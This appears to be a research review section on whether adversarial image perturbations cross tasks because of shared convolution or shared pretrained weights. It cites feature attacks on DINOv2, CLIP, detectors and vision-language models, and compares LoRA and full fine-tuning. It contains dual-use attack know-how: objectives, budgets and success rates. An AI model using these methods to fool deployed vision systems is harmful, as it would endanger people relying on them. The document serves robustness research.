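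## Shared weights as a rival explanation for cross-task transfer

The case for convolution as the cause of cross-task transfer rests on three premises:

1. Feature attacks built on image classifiers also damage detectors, segmentation networks and other systems.
2. The public targets in those experiments were convolutional, as the surrogates were.
3. Similar attacks do much less damage to most classifiers that lack convolution.

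The conclusion is that the attacks cross tasks because surrogate and target share convolution.

Later work has done little to test the second premise. *Cross-Task Attack* (2024) still used VGG-19 and a version of Inception as classifiers, YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN as detectors, and DeepLabv3 and FCN as segmentation networks. The cross-task experiments therefore used only convolutional networks, while the ImageNet comparisons tested models without convolution on the same task.

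Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if convolution was the only relevant thing the surrogate and target shared. Detectors and segmentation networks often start from a backbone pretrained on ImageNet classification, so they may also share a classifier's weights, training data or training recipe. Transfer also does not always need shared convolution, since dSVA, a generator built on two vision transformers, fools convolutional classifiers on about 92% of images.

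Identical weights cannot explain the cross-task transfer that Lu and colleagues found in 2019, because none of their seven public targets used one of the surrogate networks as its backbone. At most, surrogate and target had both been trained on ImageNet. Shared weights matter more for recent systems, because many developers now build on the same few public backbones.

### One backbone behind several tasks

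A vision foundation model is a large pretrained backbone that developers reuse for many tasks. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked 18 of them, all vision transformers, with between 21 million and 1.1 billion parameters. Their attack takes 50 steps to

minimise cos( F(x′) − μ, F(x) − μ ),

where μ is the average feature vector over a set of training images. Subtracting μ matters because the features of some models lie far from zero, which makes even unrelated images look similar by cosine.

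They fixed the perturbation's size by its peak signal-to-noise ratio, PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / r), where r is the root-mean-square change in pixel value. At their setting of 40 dB, r is about 2.6 levels. An attack that changes every pixel by the full budget of 16 levels has an r of 16, or a PSNR of about 24 dB, so it changes the image roughly six times as much.

The main test used the small version of DINOv2, a ViT-S that learned from images without labels. Pulfer and colleagues kept the backbone frozen and trained one head for classification and another for segmentation, on photographs from PASCAL VOC:

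| Change to the image | Classification accuracy | Segmentation mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| JPEG compression, quality 50 | 95.8% | 81.2 |
| Feature attack, class token | 7.9% | 19.2 |
| Feature attack, patch tokens | 0.1% | 11.6 |
| Attack on the classification loss | 0.0% | 19.8 |
| Attack on the segmentation loss | 40.6% | 9.2 |

The feature attack on patch tokens does nearly as much damage to each task as the attack designed for that task. On classification it clearly beats the segmentation attack, but on segmentation it beats the classification attack by only about 8 points. Much of the cross-task damage therefore comes from the shared backbone and does not depend on a feature objective.

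One perturbation can ruin two tasks on DINOv2, a transformer, so the effect doesn't require a convolutional backbone. Both heads fail because they receive the same damaged features. This mechanism differs from the one early papers proposed, and it doesn't require separately trained networks to have similar middle layers. Attacking the last layer, which feeds both heads directly, worked best. When Pulfer and colleagues attacked the class token in the sixth of the 12 layers, classification accuracy stayed at 91.1%.

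The attacker in this test had the target's backbone and lacked only its head, so the test is closer to a direct attack than to transfer between networks. Such attacks are still a practical threat to anyone who builds on a public backbone. Pulfer and colleagues attacked only the image encoder of PaliGemma, a model that captions images and answers questions about them, and its score on CIDEr, a standard caption metric, fell from 131.4 to 16.4.

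Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) found the same pattern with a different objective in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*. Their attack reduces the overlap between clean and perturbed attention weights, which shifts the model's attention towards patches it had mostly ignored, and moves the image's final features away from their clean values. With a budget of 8, it cut the segmentation score of a system built on DINOv2 ViT-S from 0.420 to 0.008 and roughly tripled the error of a depth estimator built on the same backbone.

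The results changed when the target had a different backbone. Silva and colleagues built perturbations on the ViT-B version of CLIP and tested them on three other models that match images with captions. The attack caused failures in 2.4% of image-to-text searches by ALBEF, 5.5% by TCL and 6.4% by the ResNet-101 version of CLIP. ALBEF and TCL also use vision transformers to process images, so sharing that architecture with the surrogate gave the attack no advantage. If this test kept the budget of 2 from their main retrieval experiments, the perturbations may have been too small to transfer.

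Pulfer and colleagues likewise found that transfer between their 18 backbones was rare and had no clear pattern. All 18 are vision transformers. Fourteen were trained on ImageNet, and the other four, all versions of DINOv2, were trained on a larger collection that includes ImageNet. Similar architecture and training data were evidently not enough to make transfer common at 40 dB. Transfer was more likely between models of different sizes that had the same pretraining method, which suggests that the training recipe matters, but it often failed between these models too.

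A larger perturbation and a better search changed this considerably. The next table shows accuracy after 32 dB attacks built on iBOT, another self-supervised ViT-B. PGD is the plain iterative attack, and SIA applies varied transformations to parts of the image while building the perturbation.

| Target, all ViT-B | Clean | PGD, features | SIA, features | SIA, label loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSN | 85.8% | 75.1% | 17.9% | 20.7% |
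| MAE | 71.5% | 49.5% | 13.5% | 17.6% |
| DINOv2 | 90.5% | 85.5% | 39.2% | 42.1% |

These backbones have different weights but evidently share weaknesses that the plain attack missed. Identical weights make it easy to attack several tasks, but attacks can transfer without them. Pulfer and colleagues did not test a convolutional network, so their results don't show whether attacks made on iBOT would have transferred to one more or less easily.

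### What fine-tuning changes

The sharpest evidence about weights comes from changing them while leaving the architecture alone. Pulfer and colleagues took three pretrained backbones and tuned each to classify ImageNet in two ways. Full tuning updates every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and adds small trainable matrices to them. The researchers then built perturbations on the original backbones and applied them to the tuned ones, with these accuracies on a ten-class subset of ImageNet:

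| Backbone | No tuning | LoRA | Full tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

Simple algebra suggests why LoRA offers so little protection. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where the product BA has a low rank, in this case 8. For a disturbance d arriving at that layer, the output changes by

(W + BA)d = Wd + B(Ad).

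The added term can only change the output within the eight directions that B spans. A ViT-B represents each token with 768 numbers, so in the other 760 directions the layer responds to d as it did before tuning. Full tuning can change the response in all 768 directions.

Both kinds of tuning use the same architecture, task and tuning data, so none of these can explain the 82-point gap for DINOv2. Pulfer and colleagues do not report the tuned models' accuracy on clean images, but the fully tuned DINOv2 scored 92.4% under attack. Even if its clean accuracy was 100%, the attack lowered it by at most 7.6 points.

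Full tuning can still leave a model vulnerable. In *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024) tuned ViT-B backbones on ten smaller datasets and attacked them with perturbations computed from the original weights. An attack that increases the distance between clean and perturbed features in the eighth layer produced an average error rate of 82% on fully tuned models and 86% on those tuned with LoRA. Their own attack, DTA, produced 93% and 95%, respectively. DTA lowers the average cosine similarity between tokens and their clean versions, and chooses the layers where this works best for each image.

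Several differences between the two studies could explain the conflict. Zheng and colleagues used a budget of 10, which allows about four times the root-mean-square change at 40 dB. Tuning on a small dataset may also change the weights less than tuning on ImageNet. Finally, Zheng and colleagues' error rates include mistakes on clean images, although this should matter little for datasets that the tuned models classify well.

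One of the harder cases fits the idea that the attack depends on weights that survive tuning. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, which look little like most of ImageNet. With a DINO backbone, the eighth-layer attack caused errors on 13.7% of images after full tuning, 62.6% after LoRA, and 85.2% after AdaptFormer, which also freezes the original weights and adds small modules beside them. With a supervised backbone, however, the rates were all between 67% and 80%, and full tuning had the highest. The backbone's pretraining method therefore affects how well the attack survives tuning.

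*Bridging the Task Gap* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares CLIP with DenseCLIP, a detector whose convolutional ResNet-50 backbone started from CLIP's weights. With a budget of 8, an attack on CLIP cut CLIP's success at finding the right caption from 46.2% to 0.1%, but lowered DenseCLIP's mAP only from 24.0 to 20.3. An attack on DenseCLIP reduced its mAP to zero but left CLIP's caption search at 42.1%. An attack that increases the spread of features also transferred poorly, with a success rate of 99.9% on detection and 8.5% on caption search.

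These plain attacks barely transfer between CLIP and DenseCLIP, even though both models use convolution, have nearly the same backbone design and started from the same weights. This result seriously challenges any account in which shared convolution is sufficient for transfer. It also challenges a simple version of the shared-weights account, in which a common origin is sufficient. However, the attacks raised each model's own task loss, and resizing may have weakened the perturbations because a detector usually takes larger images as input than CLIP does.

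Liu and colleagues also propose their own attack, MT-AdvCLIP, which succeeds on both models, at 78.8% for detection and 99.5% for caption search. (Another of their tables lists 89.8% for detection at the same setting.) The attack uses 6 levels of the budget on the detector and then 2 on CLIP. It shows that one perturbation can defeat both models, but this is not transfer, because the attack uses the gradients of both. Each pair of models in the study also has the same type of backbone, so the study does not test transfer across backbones.

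### Weaknesses inherited from ImageNet

Fine-tuned networks can also inherit weaknesses that don't help with their new task. In *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-18 classifiers trained from ImageNet weights with identical networks trained from random weights. They describe the inherited weakness in terms of non-robust features, which are patterns that help a network predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse.

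On CIFAR-10, the network that started from random weights and the one that started from ImageNet weights both classified about 95.5% of clean images correctly. Under a direct attack with a budget of only 0.5, the randomly initialized network kept 57.3% accuracy and the pretrained one kept 1.3%. On a simple dataset of noisy letters, both were almost perfect on clean images, but under the attack the randomly initialized network kept 99.9% accuracy and the pretrained one kept 2.9%. Because their clean accuracy was equal, the gap can't be explained by one network being a better classifier.

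In a second test, which is more relevant to transfer, Zhang, Sang and colleagues used the original ImageNet model to build a universal perturbation, a single pattern that pushes most images towards one chosen class. When they added it to images from the new tasks, accuracy fell clearly for the fine-tuned networks but hardly at all for those that started from random weights. Both groups of networks had the same convolutional architecture, task and final training data, so convolution cannot account for the difference.

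This is the closest existing test of weights against architecture, but it has two gaps. The attack aims at a class label, so it may not behave like a feature attack. The test also can't separate the effect of sharing specific weight values from the effect of sharing features that any network would learn from ImageNet. Adding a third group of networks, fine-tuned from a separately trained ImageNet model, would show whether the perturbation depends on the original weights or only on similar training.

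### Detectors and segmenters with transformer backbones

Feature attacks transfer across tasks when the backbone is a transformer and the source and target models started from the same weights. Zheng and colleagues built perturbations on an MAE ViT-B and applied them to a detector and a segmentation network that started from the same weights. DTA lowered the detector's mAP from 51.5 to 35.6 and the segmentation network's mIoU from 48.1 to 15.5. For the detector, they attacked only a 448 by 448 region in the corner of each image, which may have left objects elsewhere unaffected.

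Whether an attack transfers from a convolutional detector to a transformer-based one is a separate question. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, tested 11 detectors and segmentation networks, all tuned on the same driving scenes. The table shows the results for perturbations with a budget of 16, built on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. PVT, like Swin, is a transformer that shrinks its grid of tokens in stages.

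| Target | Task | Backbone | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | Detection | ResNet-50 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 92% |
| Mask R-CNN | Segmentation | ResNet-50 | 19.8 | 1.5 | 92% |
| Faster R-CNN | Detection | ResNet-101 | 30.3 | 7.5 | 75% |
| Mask R-CNN | Segmentation | ResNet-101 | 20.5 | 4.2 | 80% |
| RetinaNet | Detection | PVT | 29.8 | 12.8 | 57% |
| Mask2Former | Segmentation | Swin-T | 21.0 | 9.4 | 55% |
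| Faster R-CNN | Detection | Swin-T | 31.8 | 17.0 | 47% |

The backbone predicts the damage far better than the task does. The clearest comparison is between the two Faster R-CNN targets, which have the same kind of head, the same tuning data and similar clean scores. Replacing ResNet-101 with Swin-T reduces the drop from 75% to 47%. ResNet-101 has different layers from ResNet-50 and cannot simply have inherited its weights, so some of the transfer comes from what the two designs or their training have in common. This supports the convolution account, although two ResNets share much more than convolution, and the test includes no other convolutional design.

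In the reverse direction, perturbations built on RetinaNet with a PVT backbone lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP by 61% when it had a ResNet-50 backbone and by 53% when it had a Swin-T. The transformer-built attack did slightly more damage to the convolutional detector than to the other transformer. ResNet detectors may be easier to damage from any surrogate, which would explain part of the gap in the table.

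Chen, Monteuuis and Petit's attack raises the detector's own classification and location errors, so these results do not describe feature attacks. No one appears to have published a test of a feature attack built on a convolutional classifier and run against detectors with Swin or ViT backbones.

Other work on detectors also gives mixed results on how much the backbone matters. *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) found that transfer mostly stayed within one network structure. Perturbations built on one copy of a detector lowered the mAP of a second copy, trained on a different but overlapping set of images, from 58.7 to 13.1. In *Demiguise Attack* (2021), however, one version of the attack fooled a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone less often when built on a ResNet-50 classifier than when built on three other classifiers.

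*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) found that attacks built on DETR transferred well to other versions of DETR but poorly to Faster R-CNN. Those versions of DETR add attention layers to a ResNet backbone, and Faster R-CNN usually has a ResNet backbone too. An attack on the whole detector can exploit its later layers, and a similar backbone then does less to help the attack transfer.

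An attack can also cross tasks with neither shared weights nor shared convolution. *S4ST* (2024) is a targeted label-loss attack that rescales the image, or blocks of it, while building the perturbation. *S4ST* built perturbations on ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier, and asked vision-language models to choose the best of six labels for each image. Qwen3-VL, which reads images with a vision transformer, chose the attacker's label in 67% of cases on average, and never on clean images.

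### An experiment that would separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would vary architecture, starting weights, pretraining data and task independently. Four backbones of similar size would be enough to begin with: ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T, which are convolutional, and ViT-S and Swin-T, which use attention. Researchers would train one surrogate of each kind to classify ImageNet, all with the same recipe, and then prepare targets of each kind from four starting points:

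- the weights of the surrogate with the same architecture
- a separate ImageNet run with a different random seed
- pretraining on an equally large collection of other photographs
- random weights

Each target would learn either classification or detection from the same set of images, with the same head for each task. Perturbations from all four surrogates would be applied to all 32 resulting targets. A few extra targets trained with a different recipe would test how the recipe affects the results.

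The damage to each target would be D = 1 − (score under attack) / (clean score). In the table below, each explanation predicts a higher D in the middle column than in the last, with everything else held fixed:

| Explanation | Higher damage expected | Lower damage expected |
|---|---|---|
| Shared convolution | ConvNeXt-T, attacked from ResNet-50 | Swin-T, attacked from ResNet-50 |
| Shared weights | Target starts from the surrogate's weights | Target starts from a separate ImageNet run |
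| Shared training data | Target starts from a separate ImageNet run | Target starts from other photographs |
| Shared recipe | Target has the surrogate's recipe | Target has a different recipe |

The convolution comparison needs a transformer surrogate, ViT-S, as a control. If attacks from ViT-S also damage ConvNeXt-T more than Swin-T, convolutional targets are easier to damage whatever the surrogate. A larger gap between the two targets with a ResNet-50 surrogate than with ViT-S would be evidence for sharing.

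Networks that start from random weights often need longer training to reach the same clean accuracy, so the researchers should stop training the targets at similar clean accuracy instead of after a fixed number of rounds. They should also repeat the attacks at two sizes, such as 40 dB and a budget of 16, because shared weights may matter a great deal for small perturbations and much less for large ones. To isolate the effect of the feature objective, they should test every target with random noise of the same size and with a label-loss attack that uses the same search method.

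An experiment that needs much less compute could address the conflict over full tuning. Researchers could save a backbone at regular intervals while tuning all its weights, then apply one fixed set of perturbations from the original model to every saved copy. Repeating this on ImageNet and on a small dataset, at both perturbation sizes, would show how much the weights have to change before the attack stops working.
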